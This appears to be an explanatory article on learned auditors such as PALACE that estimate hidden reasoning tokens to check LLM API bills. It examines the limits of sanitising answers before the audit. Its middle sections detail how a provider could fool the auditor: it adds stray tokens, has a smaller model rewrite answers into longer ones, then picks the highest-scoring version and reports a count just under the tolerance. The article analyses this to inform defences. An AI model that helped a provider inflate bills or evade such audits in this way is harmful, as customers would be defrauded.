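# Rewriting answers to mislead learned auditors, and the limits of input sanitisation

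## Learned auditors and what sanitising an answer can and cannot remove

A learned auditor is a model trained to read another party's text and estimate a quantity used to check that party. One use is checking bills. Companies that run large language models charge by the amount of text their models generate, but customers never see much of that text. Researchers have therefore proposed auditors that estimate the amount of hidden text from the answer the customer receives. The company being audited also writes that answer, so it could word it to raise the estimate. An obvious precaution is to clean the answer before the auditor reads it, but how much this helps depends on what the cleaning can remove.

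Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text produced by a program called a tokeniser. A token is often a whole short word, and sometimes a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Charging per token is now the standard way to price commercial language models (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, *Token Inflation*, 2026). Since late 2024, the leading models have also generated hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, writing out their working as they try approaches and drop the ones that fail. The user pays for these tokens without seeing them.

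Companies have ordinary reasons to hide a model's raw reasoning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, observe that the reasoning is long and noisy, that publishing it would help competitors copy the model and help attackers get around its safeguards, and that hiding it lets a company change its internal systems without changing what customers see. They accept that full disclosure is impractical and look for audits that don't require it.

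### How providers bill for reasoning the user cannot see

A provider is the company that runs the model, sends its answers to the user and reports the bill. Developer guides from three of the largest providers describe much the same arrangement for reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide for its Claude models, states that reasoning tokens count as output tokens even when the response shows none of the reasoning. No setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary written by a different model or receive an empty field, which is the default on newer models. Either way, they pay for the full reasoning, and Anthropic warns that the billed count will not match the tokens visible in the response. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the developer can send it back unread in the next turn of the conversation.

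OpenAI also bills hidden reasoning tokens as output. OpenAI says a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them for one request, and it reports the number in a usage record attached to the response. If the reasoning uses up the limit the developer has set, the developer can pay for a request that returns no visible answer. For its Gemini models, Google charges for output tokens plus all thinking tokens, although it returns only a summary of the thoughts. Google also fills in the field that reports the thinking token count.

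An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* contains a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. That leaves at most 162 tokens for the visible answer. OpenAI lists its GPT-6 Astra model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for requests of ordinary length. At those rates, the sample request would cost about 6.0 cents, including 5.1 cents for hidden reasoning. If the record had shown 2,048 reasoning tokens instead, the bill would be 11.1 cents for the same visible answer, and the user could not tell from what they received which count was right. The hidden share can be much larger than this. Sun and colleagues measured four OpenAI models in 2025 and found between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token.

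Users catch some billing errors, mostly by comparing a provider's figures with one another. In *Gpt-5.6* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who runs chess games between models reported a charge for 466,818 output tokens. The same usage record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens, and the visible answer was a chess move four characters long. By the user's timings, generating 466,818 tokens would have required a speed of about 2,000 tokens a second, while 21,064 tokens implied a speed in line with the user's other calls, which ran at 60 to 92 tokens a second. OpenAI staff passed the reports on for investigation, and the thread ends without a confirmed cause.

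That complaint was possible because two fields in one record disagreed. A provider that deliberately overcharged would raise both fields together, and it could delay its answers to match. Comparing the provider's own numbers therefore works well for finding accidental errors but is unlikely to expose fraud.

Billing errors also happen in the user's favour. In *URGENT* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, customers complained that the cost of one Gemini model had risen several-fold in March. The product lead for the Gemini API replied that, until then, a bug had given customers on default settings their thinking tokens for free. So a wrong bill, or a sudden jump in one, is weak evidence of anything more than a mistake.

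The adversary in this research is a provider that knowingly reports more tokens than its model generated. Hoque and colleagues assume such a provider to find out what existing audits would miss. Sun and colleagues describe providers whose interests may diverge from their users' because of profit and opacity, without attributing malice to them. Neither group shows that a named company has cheated, and a possible incentive to cheat is not evidence of cheating.

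### What the auditor reads and what a sanitiser changes

A user sends a prompt P. The provider's model generates hidden reasoning and then an answer A, and the provider returns A to the user with a reported count m of hidden tokens. A learned auditor is a function f(P, A) that estimates the hidden count. PALACE, a research system that Hoque and colleagues attacked, is one such auditor. The audit compares m with f(P, A) and flags the provider if they differ too much.

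The permitted distance, called the tolerance, cannot be small. A model may reason at length or only briefly before it writes the same answer, so an honest count can be far from any estimate. Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks to predict how many reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible, had generated. On four problem sets, between 20% and 29% of the predictions were within a quarter of the true number. Larger predictors should do better, but no predictor can detect a difference in reasoning that did not affect the prompt or the answer.

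Hoque and colleagues use "proxy gap" for the difference between what an audit measures and what it should establish. The audit should establish how many tokens the model generated, but it measures whether the provider's report agrees with an estimate. The provider also controls part of the evidence, since it writes the answer A. If rewording A raises the estimate by 100 tokens, the provider can add 100 tokens to its report, and the two will differ by the same amount as before.

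A sanitiser S is a fixed step that cleans or normalises the answer before the auditor reads it, so the audit computes f(P, S(A)) instead of f(P, A). A typical sanitiser strips stray characters from the end of the text, collapses repeated spaces and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with their usual equivalents. Hoque and colleagues consider a version that cuts off incomplete endings or rejects unusual ones.

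Suppose the provider replaces A with another text A′. If S(A′) = S(A), the auditor receives the same input and returns the same estimate. This holds for any f, even a badly trained one that responds to irrelevant details of its input. If S(A′) and S(A) differ, the sanitiser guarantees nothing, and whether the estimate changes depends on f.

The room that S leaves open has a simple definition. Write M(A) for the set of all texts that state the same content as A in natural, grammatical language: its meaning-preserving rewrites, together with A itself. Then

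slack(P, A) = the largest value of f(P, S(A′)) − f(P, S(A)), over all A′ in M(A)

The slack is never below zero, because the provider can always send A unchanged. It equals zero if S turns every rewrite into the same text. It also equals zero if no rewrite raises the estimate, which is a property of f and would hold without a sanitiser. A defender can therefore try to reduce the slack by making S map more texts to the same output or by making f less sensitive to rewriting.

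The following example and its estimates are invented to show what S removes and what it leaves. The prompt asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2 hours.

| Answer the provider sends | Answer after S | Estimate without S | Estimate with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average speed is 90 km/h. | The same | 400 | 400 |
| The average speed is 90 km/h. ;; # | The average speed is 90 km/h. | 460 | 400 |
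| Over the 180 km that it covered in 2 hours, the train travelled at an average speed of 90 km/h. | The same | 520 | 520 |

If the tolerance is 150 tokens, the provider can report up to 550 hidden tokens with the plain answer before the audit flags it. The stray characters would have raised that limit to 610, but the sanitiser S brings it back to 550. The fuller answer raises the limit to 670 even when S works correctly. The slack in this example is therefore at least 120 tokens, and some other wording might increase it.

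The fuller answer contains no defect that a stricter rule in S could detect. It is correct and grammatical, and an honest provider might well have sent it, so a sanitiser that rejected it would also reject a great many honest answers.

A string rule works on characters, and a sensible one leaves well-formed text unchanged, so S(A′) = A′ whenever A′ is well formed. The difficulty is that two different well-formed answers therefore remain different after cleaning. The rule groups each clean text only with its own damaged copies.

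Grouping answers by meaning gives far larger groups. An answer with ten places where either of two wordings would do has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. If its four sentences can stand in any order, there are 24 times as many, or 24,576. A reader would accept any of them as the same answer, but S passes all of them to the auditor as separate inputs, and the provider needs only one with a high estimate.

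Cruder string rules merge more texts, including some that differ in meaning. A rule that deletes exclamation marks turns 5!, which equals 120, into 5, and a rule that drops common short words may drop "not". Length is a harder problem because it is probably a useful clue. Questions that need long working often get longer answers, so an auditor without access to length would make less accurate estimates. Honest providers would then need a wider tolerance, which would give a dishonest provider back some of the room it had lost through the slack.

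To merge texts that mean the same thing, a defender currently needs another language model to judge their meaning. The cleaning step then relies on a second model that reads the provider's text and can make its own mistakes, rather than on a short list of rules that anyone can inspect.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows or learns what a defence does and changes the attack to suit. A defence can look perfect against an attacker who never changes. For example, a sanitiser that strips every stray ending defeats a provider that keeps appending them, but an adaptive provider rewords the answer instead. Hoque and colleagues found that longer rewrites with the same meaning did raise PALACE's estimates.

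Computer security has long assumed that attackers know the system. Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt this assumption, and the best-known lessons come from image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. In the 2010s, researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Researchers then proposed many defences, some of which cleaned the image before classification.

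In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven owed at least part of their apparent strength to making the classifier's gradient unusable or misleading. The gradient is a calculation of how each pixel should change to push the classifier towards a mistake. The usual attacks rely on it, so they failed, although images that fooled the classifier still existed. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

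One of their methods is directly relevant to sanitisers. A step that cleans images must leave a normal image looking much the same, or the classifier stops working on honest inputs. An attacker can therefore plan the attack almost as though the step were absent. Text sanitisers have the same weakness, since they must let ordinary prose through.

Researchers who proposed later defences knew that they had to test against adaptive attacks, and most of them tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and showed that each was far weaker than reported. The original tests were often described as adaptive but used a standard attack with only slight adjustments. No single method worked on all thirteen, and the team had to study how each defence operated before designing an attack for it.

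The reason is that slack is a maximum over every rewrite that keeps the meaning, and an experiment tries only some of them. A successful rewrite proves that the slack is at least as large as the effect it produced. Even after a hundred failures, an untried rewrite might succeed, particularly if the tester chose the failed ones without considering how S and f work.

Image researchers could usually limit how much each pixel changed and check the limit by arithmetic. No comparable measure exists for the meaning of text. Whether a fuller answer has the same meaning or adds slightly to it is a matter of judgement, so the boundary of M(A) is unclear, and two careful testers could disagree about whether an attack had stayed within the rules.

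The provider in a billing audit is also unusually well placed to adapt. It writes every answer, so it needs no special access to change one. According to Hoque and colleagues, it can often run the audit itself before filing its report to see whether a given wording and count would pass.

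## How PALACE estimates hidden reasoning tokens from the visible answer

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced PALACE to estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens from a prompt and its answer, in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*. They chose prediction because they thought cryptographic records offered little assurance while the provider runs the whole system and can choose what to expose. CoIn, their earlier audit, also needs the provider to take part in each check. PALACE needs no hidden text at the time of the audit and no extra queries, so a customer could run it on answers they have already received.

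Overstating hidden token counts can add a lot to a bill. Wang and colleagues cite a run of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Hidden reasoning made up more than 60% of the cost, so overstating the hidden tokens by 30% would have added about $12,000.

### Training the auditor and running an audit

The provider first releases a sample of prompts, full reasoning and final answers. Wang and colleagues require the sample to be verifiable and to come entirely from the provider's own models. The auditor can count the tokens in each piece of reasoning and use the true counts to train PALACE. PALACE therefore needs access to the hidden reasoning during training, but not during an audit.

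The PALACE experiments used public data, with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it. The data covered mathematics, programming, medicine and general questions, and the mathematics set alone had 220,000 problems. The results therefore show how well PALACE estimates reasoning tokens for two open models, and its accuracy on a commercial model with hidden reasoning could differ.

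The auditor is a small language model. Wang and colleagues tried four models from the Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first trained each model on general questions to predict the token count. For each domain, they then trained an adapter, which is a set of parameter changes that the auditor can load when needed.

The adapters come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For each training example, the auditor writes several estimates, each after a short piece of reasoning of its own. Training then favours the estimates that score above the group's average. The score is

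reward = max(0, 1 − |estimate − truth| / truth)

Wang and colleagues include a usage record showing that OpenAI's o4-mini used 2,624 reasoning tokens to solve a problem about a ship's speed and gave an answer of 326 tokens. If the reasoning count is correct and the auditor estimates 2,000, the estimate is off by 624 tokens, or 23.8%, and the reward is 0.76. An estimate of at least twice the true count receives no reward.

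This reward can favour low guesses when the true token count is uncertain. Suppose the same prompt and answer are equally likely to follow 1,000 or 3,000 hidden tokens. An auditor that always guesses 1,000 earns 1 half the time and 0.33 the other half, for an average of 0.67. Always guessing 3,000 earns an average of 0.5, and always guessing the midpoint earns 0.33. This preference for low guesses could make some honest bills look too high.

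A separate classifier, called the router, selects which adapter to load. Its only input is the user's prompt, so the provider cannot change the choice of adapter by rewording its answer. Wang and colleagues found that using the router gave more accurate estimates on nearly every task than a single adapter trained on all four domains together.

In an audit, the user submits the prompt and the answer, the router picks an adapter, and the model estimates the number of hidden reasoning tokens. PALACE widens the estimate into a range and flags the answer if the provider's reported count falls outside it. Wang and colleagues treat a high proportion of flagged answers, or a large gap between the reported and estimated totals, as a sign of inflation.

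### Accuracy on single answers and on totals

Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it lies within 33% of the true number. As a baseline, they trained a two-layer neural network that receives only the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The table compares that network with PALACE built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave the best results for general questions and mathematics.

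| Domain | Correct, lengths only | Correct, PALACE | Average error, lengths only | Average error, PALACE | Aggregated error, lengths only | Aggregated error, PALACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 67.9% | 88.4% | 26.4% | 18.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 27.1% | 63.8% | 87.5% | 36.5% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 45.0% | 58.4% | 87.4% | 48.5% | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 45.0% | 59.7% | 79.0% | 33.6% | 1.4% | 16.7% |

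Compared with what a fixed guess would achieve, 63.8% on mathematics is a stronger result than 88.4% on general questions, because the true counts for general questions vary so little. For a side experiment, Wang and colleagues divided each set into five bands with roughly equal numbers of examples. The middle three bands, or about 60% of the examples, run from 500 to 1,100 tokens for general questions and from 2,000 to 10,000 for mathematics. If the counts are spread evenly within each band, an auditor that ignored its input and always answered 750 would be correct on more than half of the general questions, while the best fixed guess for mathematics would be correct on only about 30%.

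Reinforcement learning helped some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues also trained the same models to output a number directly, without writing reasoning first. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this simpler method got 35.8% of programming estimates right, against PALACE's 58.4%. On general questions the difference was under three points, and with the smallest Llama model PALACE did slightly worse on programming. The simpler method often did better when the auditor made five guesses and any one of them could count as correct, but in a real audit there is no way to tell which of the five is right.

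The accuracy figures also imply that, with a tolerance of about 33%, PALACE would flag roughly 12% of honest answers to general questions and 36% of honest answers in mathematics. One flagged answer is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. An auditor would need to check many answers and know how many flags an honest provider normally gets.

Average error measures how far off the estimate for one answer typically is, while aggregated error compares the total of the estimates with the total of the true counts, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. If two answers each took 1,000 hidden tokens and the auditor estimates 600 and 1,400, the average error is 40% and the aggregated error is zero.

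This explains why the length-only network has the lower aggregated error in every domain, even though its mathematics estimates are off by 87% on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that it memorised the overall distribution of lengths. A predictor that returned the average length for every request would also get the total right if the customer's questions resembled the training set. If the questions were unusually hard, its total would be much too low, and an honest provider would appear to be overcharging.

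An audit needs both measures. Even with perfect estimates, a provider could overstate every count by 30%, as in the o3 example, and stay within a 33% tolerance each time. The total would reveal the overstatement, because PALACE's totals in the table are within 5% to 17% of the truth. Neither test would reliably catch an overstatement smaller than the error in those totals.

Some of the error is probably unavoidable for any auditor. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent 60 competition mathematics problems to three commercial models six times each. The longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest on average, and 9.7 times as many in the most extreme case. The standard deviation averaged 29% of the mean. If the runs followed a bell curve with that spread, an auditor that knew each problem's exact average would still miss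 by more than 33% about a quarter of the time, unless the answer contained some clue to that run's token count. The models and problems differ from PALACE's, but the comparison suggests that 64% on mathematics may not be very far from the best possible result.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026), a study of newer models, takes this variation as established and describes a case where the visible answer reveals almost nothing about the hidden reasoning. A Claude Sonnet model on low effort solved two problems from a 2025 mathematics contest in about 10 billed tokens each, too few to include any hidden reasoning. For the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, but the visible reply was still just a short final answer. Moon suspects that the model recalled the 2025 answers from its training data. An auditor that saw only the replies could hardly have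 told these cases apart.

### What PALACE needs from the provider

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PALACE depends on a small dataset released by the provider, and that more varied or better validated samples could widen its coverage. They also acknowledge that it uses only prompts and answers, and suggest that additional signals, such as lightweight metadata, might help with unusual or disguised reasoning. Sun and colleagues had already warned that, without representative data from the provider, predictions might not carry over to new tasks or to proprietary models.

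The dataset is awkward for the provider because it contains the kind of text that the provider hides for commercial reasons. The reward uses only the token count, so the provider could in principle release counts and withhold the reasoning. The auditor would then have to trust the kind of counts that the audit is meant to check. The auditor would also have to request data repeatedly, since each adapter fits one domain and one of the provider's models. As Hoque and colleagues point out, the provider controls both the training data and the answers that PALACE later reads.

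### Answer length as a clue

PALACE's prompt contains the problem, the answer and the number of tokens in each, so PALACE does not have to work out the answer's length. Wang and colleagues included these counts to make training more stable and improve the estimates, because length correlates with the complexity of the reasoning.

The length-only network, which uses just the two counts, was correct 68% of the time on general questions, clearly better than a fixed guess. On mathematics it was correct 27% of the time, no better than a fixed guess. PALACE's advantage in mathematics must therefore come largely from the content of the problem and the answer. Length may still matter to PALACE, since a model that reads the whole text can combine length with other clues.

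The length-only figures are uncertain. Similar networks that Sun and colleagues trained earlier came within 25% of the true count on only 20% of general questions. The wider margin of 33% is unlikely to explain the whole rise to 68%. Accuracy seems to depend a lot on how the network is trained, and a better network might make more accurate estimates from the same two numbers.

Most of the useful information is probably in the length of the answer, which the provider sets. The length of the user's prompt barely helps to predict cost. When Chen and colleagues used it to predict the cost of a request, their average error was $0.0394, against $0.0398 for always guessing the mean.

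### Why an informative clue can be unsafe

In honest data, answer length helps predict the number of hidden reasoning tokens because harder questions tend to lengthen both the reasoning and the answer. If an auditor learns from such data that hidden reasoning is about ten times as long as the answer, it will estimate 3,000 hidden tokens for a 300-token answer. If the provider then pads that answer to 400 tokens, the estimate rises to 4,000, although the model still generated 3,000 hidden tokens.

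The auditor correctly learned that 400-token answers in the honest data followed about 4,000 tokens of reasoning on average. But the padded answer is that long for a different reason, so its length no longer indicates how difficult the question was. Accuracy tests like those in the table cannot reveal this problem, because the test answers come from the same honest source as the training answers.

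Providers can easily change the length of a model's output. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways for a provider to make a model write more. Each one made the average output of four open models more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average.

Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in which an app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones. Phone use can help predict income, and some lenders already base credit scores on it. The researchers then offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. When participants could see how the app made its guesses, standard prediction methods performed 23% worse on average.

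Björkegren and colleagues also built a predictor that accounts for how hard each behaviour is to fake. Making more calls, for example, is easier than receiving more. Their method cut the loss caused by disclosing the rule to about 8%. In a billing audit, the method would give answer length very little weight, because the provider writes the answer and can charge for the extra visible tokens.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains why correcting for manipulation afterwards is not enough. Some providers pad their answers more than others, so a long answer may reflect either a hard question or heavy padding. If every provider padded by the same amount, an auditor could subtract it. The more weight the auditor gives to length, the more providers gain from padding, and the less informative length becomes.

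They recommend committing to a lower weight than the data seem to justify. In their illustration, data collected before anyone has a reason to manipulate support a weight of 1. A decision-maker who keeps refitting the rule as people respond might settle at 0.7, but holding the weight at about 0.6 would make decisions more accurate because people would manipulate less. For a billing auditor, a lower weight on length would make estimates for honest providers less accurate. The auditor would also struggle to find the right weight by refitting, because refitting requires the true counts, which are hidden unless the provider releases them.

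## Longer answers that raise PALACE's estimate

PALACE's training rewards accuracy on honest answers, so it doesn't discourage the auditor from relying on answer length. Hoque and colleagues tested whether a provider could exploit this by changing an answer after the reasoning ended. They first added meaningless endings, then rewrote whole answers to make them longer.

### From stray endings to full rewrites

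Hoque and colleagues used the official PALACE auditor with its domain adapters because that version had been more accurate than the general-purpose one in the original evaluation. The questions and answers came from Glaive reasoning-v1-20m, a public dataset that also contains the reasoning behind each answer. In a sample of 15,000 entries, the reasoning averaged 954 tokens, with a standard deviation of 655. Wang and colleagues' description of their own general-question data fits the same dataset, so PALACE was probably tested on data similar to what it was trained on.

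Every test kept the user's prompt fixed and changed only the answer. The hidden reasoning was already complete, so its true length could not change, and an ideal auditor would have given the same estimate for the original and changed answers. Hoque and colleagues measured how much PALACE's estimate rose.

The simplest change was to add one meaningless token to the end of the answer. Three such endings raised the estimate by an average of 58.6, 73.7 and 82.4 tokens, or about 6% to 9% for an average Glaive question. Their success rates were between 75% and 82%. An appendix to the paper describes the plotted changes as medians, not averages, so the typical shift is slightly uncertain.

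Which endings work depends on the auditor. Hoque and colleagues accept that a different language model inside PALACE might not respond to these tokens, but a provider could look for others that affect the new model. A customer who read the answer might notice the odd ending, but many answers go straight into other software without anyone reading them.

The obvious remedy is a sanitiser that trims or rejects odd endings, which would place little burden on honest providers. Hoque and colleagues expect it to help against them, then consider an attack that it should not affect.

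For that attack, a separate language model, Qwen3-14B, rewrote each answer in eight styles: active, passive, formal, casual, synonym-substituted, concise, verbose and long. It was instructed to preserve the meaning, add no facts and keep the text natural and grammatical. PALACE then received the original prompt with each version of the answer. The long versions raised its estimate by 30.30% on average, and the verbose versions, which were supposed to be only slightly more detailed than the original, raised it by 16.62%.

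Hoque and colleagues also recorded which of the nine versions, including the original, received the highest estimate. The long version ranked first in 58.0% of cases, the verbose version in 19.5% and the original in 3.0%. The other six styles accounted for the remaining 19.5%.

Some rewrite therefore scored higher than the original about 97% of the time, but that figure exaggerates the effect. If wording shifted the estimates at random, each of the nine versions would score highest in about 11% of cases, and some rewrite would still beat the original 89% of the time. The 58% for long versions is better evidence, since it is more than five times what chance would produce. The reported shares are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a sample of 200 answers. Even with so few answers, chance would rarely move the 58% by more than about seven points.

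A provider could probably do better than 30.30% with the same rewrites. In up to 42% of cases, a version other than the long one had the highest estimate. A provider with a copy of PALACE could run it on all nine versions and send the one with the highest estimate.

### What a longer answer adds to the bill

Suppose an auditor flags any report more than 33% above PALACE's estimate, the same margin that Wang and colleagues used to judge accuracy. If the model generated 950 hidden tokens, close to the Glaive average, and PALACE correctly estimates 950 from the plain answer, the provider could report up to 1,264 tokens without a flag. A long rewrite with the average effect would raise the estimate to about 1,238 and the highest unflagged report to 1,646. The limit rises by more than the estimate because the tolerance is a percentage of the estimate.

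The table shows what these counts would cost at $50 per million output tokens, the listed price of GPT-6 Astra. The visible answer lengths are invented.

| What the provider does | Hidden tokens reported | Visible tokens | Bill for output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the plain answer and reports honestly | 950 | 300 | 6.25 cents |
| Sends the plain answer and reports up to the limit | 1,264 | 300 | 7.82 cents |
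| Sends a long rewrite and reports PALACE's new estimate | 1,238 | 450 | 8.44 cents |
| Sends a long rewrite and reports up to the new limit | 1,646 | 450 | 10.48 cents |

Reporting 1,238 tokens is the safest way to overcharge in this example, because that count equals PALACE's estimate and so would pass under any tolerance.

The overstatement would also pass a check on totals, although the same check would catch it if the answers were plain. If the provider rewrote every answer, PALACE's total would rise by about 30% too, and the discrepancy would largely disappear. A provider that always reported up to the new limit would earn more, but its total would be a third higher than PALACE's, a gap that would be easy to notice.

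The longer answer also adds to the bill directly. When the provider reports 1,238 hidden tokens, it collects 2.19 cents more than an honest provider would. Of this, 1.44 cents pays for hidden tokens that no model generated, and 0.75 cents pays for extra visible text. Hoque and colleagues call the attack self-consistent because the same change increases the billable output and makes the higher hidden count look plausible. A customer who counted the visible tokens would find nothing wrong, but would be paying the large model's price for text written by a much smaller one. This resembles another kind of cheating, in which a provider secretly serves a cheaper model than it advertises.

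The cost of running the rewriter offsets some of these gains. Hoque and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single A100 graphics processor, and running the rewriter was among the most demanding parts. Commercial prices give a rough cost per answer. In early 2026, Google charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Flash, according to Chen and colleagues in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*. At those rates, reading the 300-token answer and writing the 450-token version would cost 0.15 cents, about a fifteenth of the extra revenue. A provider running its own 14-billion-parameter model would probably pay less, and Hoque and colleagues expect even smaller models to manage the task, since rewriting an answer is easier than working one out.

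A provider might not need a separate rewriter. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen and colleagues lengthened answers by giving the answering model a hidden instruction. GPT-5.6, acting as a judge, rated 97.0% of a sample of these answers as natural, against 98.5% without the instruction. Average accuracy was 79.8% with the instruction and 77.9% without it. The lengthened answers were more than ten times as long as normal. Chen and colleagues did not run PALACE on them, so it is unknown whether its estimates would keep rising with length.

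Both methods need some freedom in how the answer is written. If a customer asks for a single number or a fixed data format, a provider can hardly lengthen the answer without visibly ignoring the request. Rewriting also delays the answer, because it can't start until the original text is finished. A customer who believes the model is reasoning at length would probably not find the delay suspicious.

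### Why longer answers get higher estimates

Hoque and colleagues point out that the long and verbose versions mainly add length. They conclude that PALACE's estimates depend partly on how the provider presents the answer, not only on the length of the reasoning.

A likely cause is the answer's token count, which PALACE receives along with the text. Wang and colleagues also state in PALACE's instructions that more complex problems generally require more tokens. Lengthening the answer therefore raises a number that PALACE has learned to use in its estimate.

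This explanation is an inference. The rewrites changed the text and, presumably, the stated count together, so the results cannot separate their effects. The added detail may have raised PALACE's estimate instead, and it might still do so if the count were missing.

The stray endings also show that length alone cannot explain the higher estimates. Each ending added one token, yet the average estimates rose by 59 to 82 tokens. Even an auditor that predicted ten hidden tokens for every visible one would have added only ten. PALACE must also respond to particular pieces of text, perhaps because similar text appeared in answers to harder problems during training.

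A researcher could separate the two effects by changing the stated count and the answer one at a time. If the count produced most of the increase, a defender could remove it, although the estimates for honest answers might become less accurate. If the text produced most of it, the defender would probably have to retrain PALACE, for example on short and long versions of every training answer, with each version labelled with that answer's true count so that length alone no longer predicted the count.

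### Whether a better predictor would be enough

Hoque and colleagues argue that such improvements would not solve the underlying problem. They attribute the attack to the proxy gap, which lets a false report pass, and to the provider's control over the evidence, which makes the gap easy to exploit. A more robust predictor would respond less to wording, but it would still only estimate the count.

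For a single answer, this argument holds for any predictor. Suppose the same prompt and answer sometimes follow 700 hidden tokens and sometimes 1,400. The predictor receives identical input both times, so it returns the same estimate. If the audit accepts an honest report of 1,400, it must also accept a report of 1,400 when the model generated only 700.

Models can use very different numbers of hidden thinking tokens to produce similar answers. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen and colleagues show two correct solutions to the same competition problem about a lottery, which follow nearly the same steps in 562 and 586 visible tokens. GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens, and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. PALACE has separate adapters for different models, so this difference would distort its estimate only if a provider secretly swapped one model for another.

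Repeated runs of one model also vary. In preliminary tests, Moon sent the same contest problem to a Claude Sonnet model several times at high effort. Some runs gave wrong answers using few tokens, while others reached the output limit without giving an answer. When there is no answer, PALACE must base its estimate on the prompt alone.

The argument is weaker for a whole bill, because random differences between runs mostly cancel over many requests. Chen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 29% between runs. At that level, the total for 1,000 independent requests with similar expected counts would vary by only about 1%. A predictor that was right on average could therefore check a large bill closely, even if it could not verify any single count. Rewriting defeats this check because it pushes the estimates in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel.

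In the example with 950 hidden tokens, a predictor that ignored rewording would lower the highest unflagged report from 1,646 to 1,264. It would also make the check on totals work again. PALACE's total for general questions was within 4.8% of the truth, which is fewer than 50 tokens per request in the example. That would be a large improvement for a customer who could otherwise be overcharged by 30% without noticing, although it would not verify any individual count. Hoque and colleagues conclude that existing audits can discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee an accurate bill.

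The 4.8% figure also depends on the provider supplying genuine training data. Hoque and colleagues showed that a provider could bias the auditor by tampering with that data.

A defender could also build a predictor that reads only the prompt. The user writes the prompt, so the provider would have nothing to rewrite. This predictor would probably be much less accurate. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the cost of a request from similar earlier requests, and their predictions were poor for models whose costs vary widely. A prompt-only auditor might still be useful for large bills if its errors cancelled out and its training data was sound.

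### How far the evidence goes

Hoque and colleagues argue that normalisation would miss the rewrites because they contain no obvious anomalies, but they don't report cleaning the rewritten answers and rerunning PALACE on them. They also don't report how much of the effect of stray endings a sanitiser would remove, or how many honest answers it would reject.

A rule that trims endings hardly needs testing, since it leaves well-formed text unchanged. But a more ambitious cleaning step, such as a language model that simplifies every answer before the audit, would change a long rewrite considerably. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the 30% increase would remain.

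It is less certain that the rewrites kept the same meaning. Hoque and colleagues instructed the rewriter to preserve it, but they report no independent check by people or by another model. The instructions may also conflict, because it is hard to make a short answer much longer without adding anything. If the original answer gave only a train's average speed, a longer version might also show the division. That extra working could partly justify a higher estimate of hidden reasoning from PALACE.

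The customer would be overcharged either way, because the number of hidden tokens has not changed, but the difference affects the choice of defence. If the long versions contain new explanations, PALACE is responding partly to content, and a cleaning step that preserves meaning would keep those explanations. The rewriter might also introduce mistakes, and a provider whose answers became less reliable could lose customers. The calculation above does not include that loss.

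The rewriting results come from one auditor, one dataset and one rewriter, so they do not show how another learned auditor would respond to longer answers. Hoque and colleagues attacked two other billing audits in the same paper, but with different methods, because those audits check different evidence. General questions may also be an unusually favourable case for the attack. PALACE seems to rely more on content in mathematics, so longer wording might move its estimates less there. Some of the frameworks and model weights behind these experiments are not public, which makes the results harder to repeat.

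Hoque and colleagues also measured changes in PALACE's estimates and did not run a complete audit of a dishonest provider. For a single answer, the higher permitted report can be calculated directly from the higher estimate. But 30.30% is an average, so some rewrites must have raised the estimate by less. A provider that added 30% to every report would sometimes exceed the estimate by more than it intended. It could avoid this by running PALACE on each answer before reporting, but only if it had access to the auditor or a close copy.

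Later work on token billing has pursued other approaches rather than making PALACE more robust. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites the attacks by Hoque and colleagues as an example of token inflation and proposes receipts that tie each charge to a metered run of the model.

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen and colleagues developed a test for providers that secretly lengthen visible answers. The customer sends each question twice, the second time with a request for more detail. An honest service should write much more the second time, while a service that already lengthens its answers should add less. The test raised false alarms in fewer than 2% of audits on average. It flagged seven of 15 commercial services, though Chen and colleagues stress that this does not prove manipulation, since they could not see how the services were set up.

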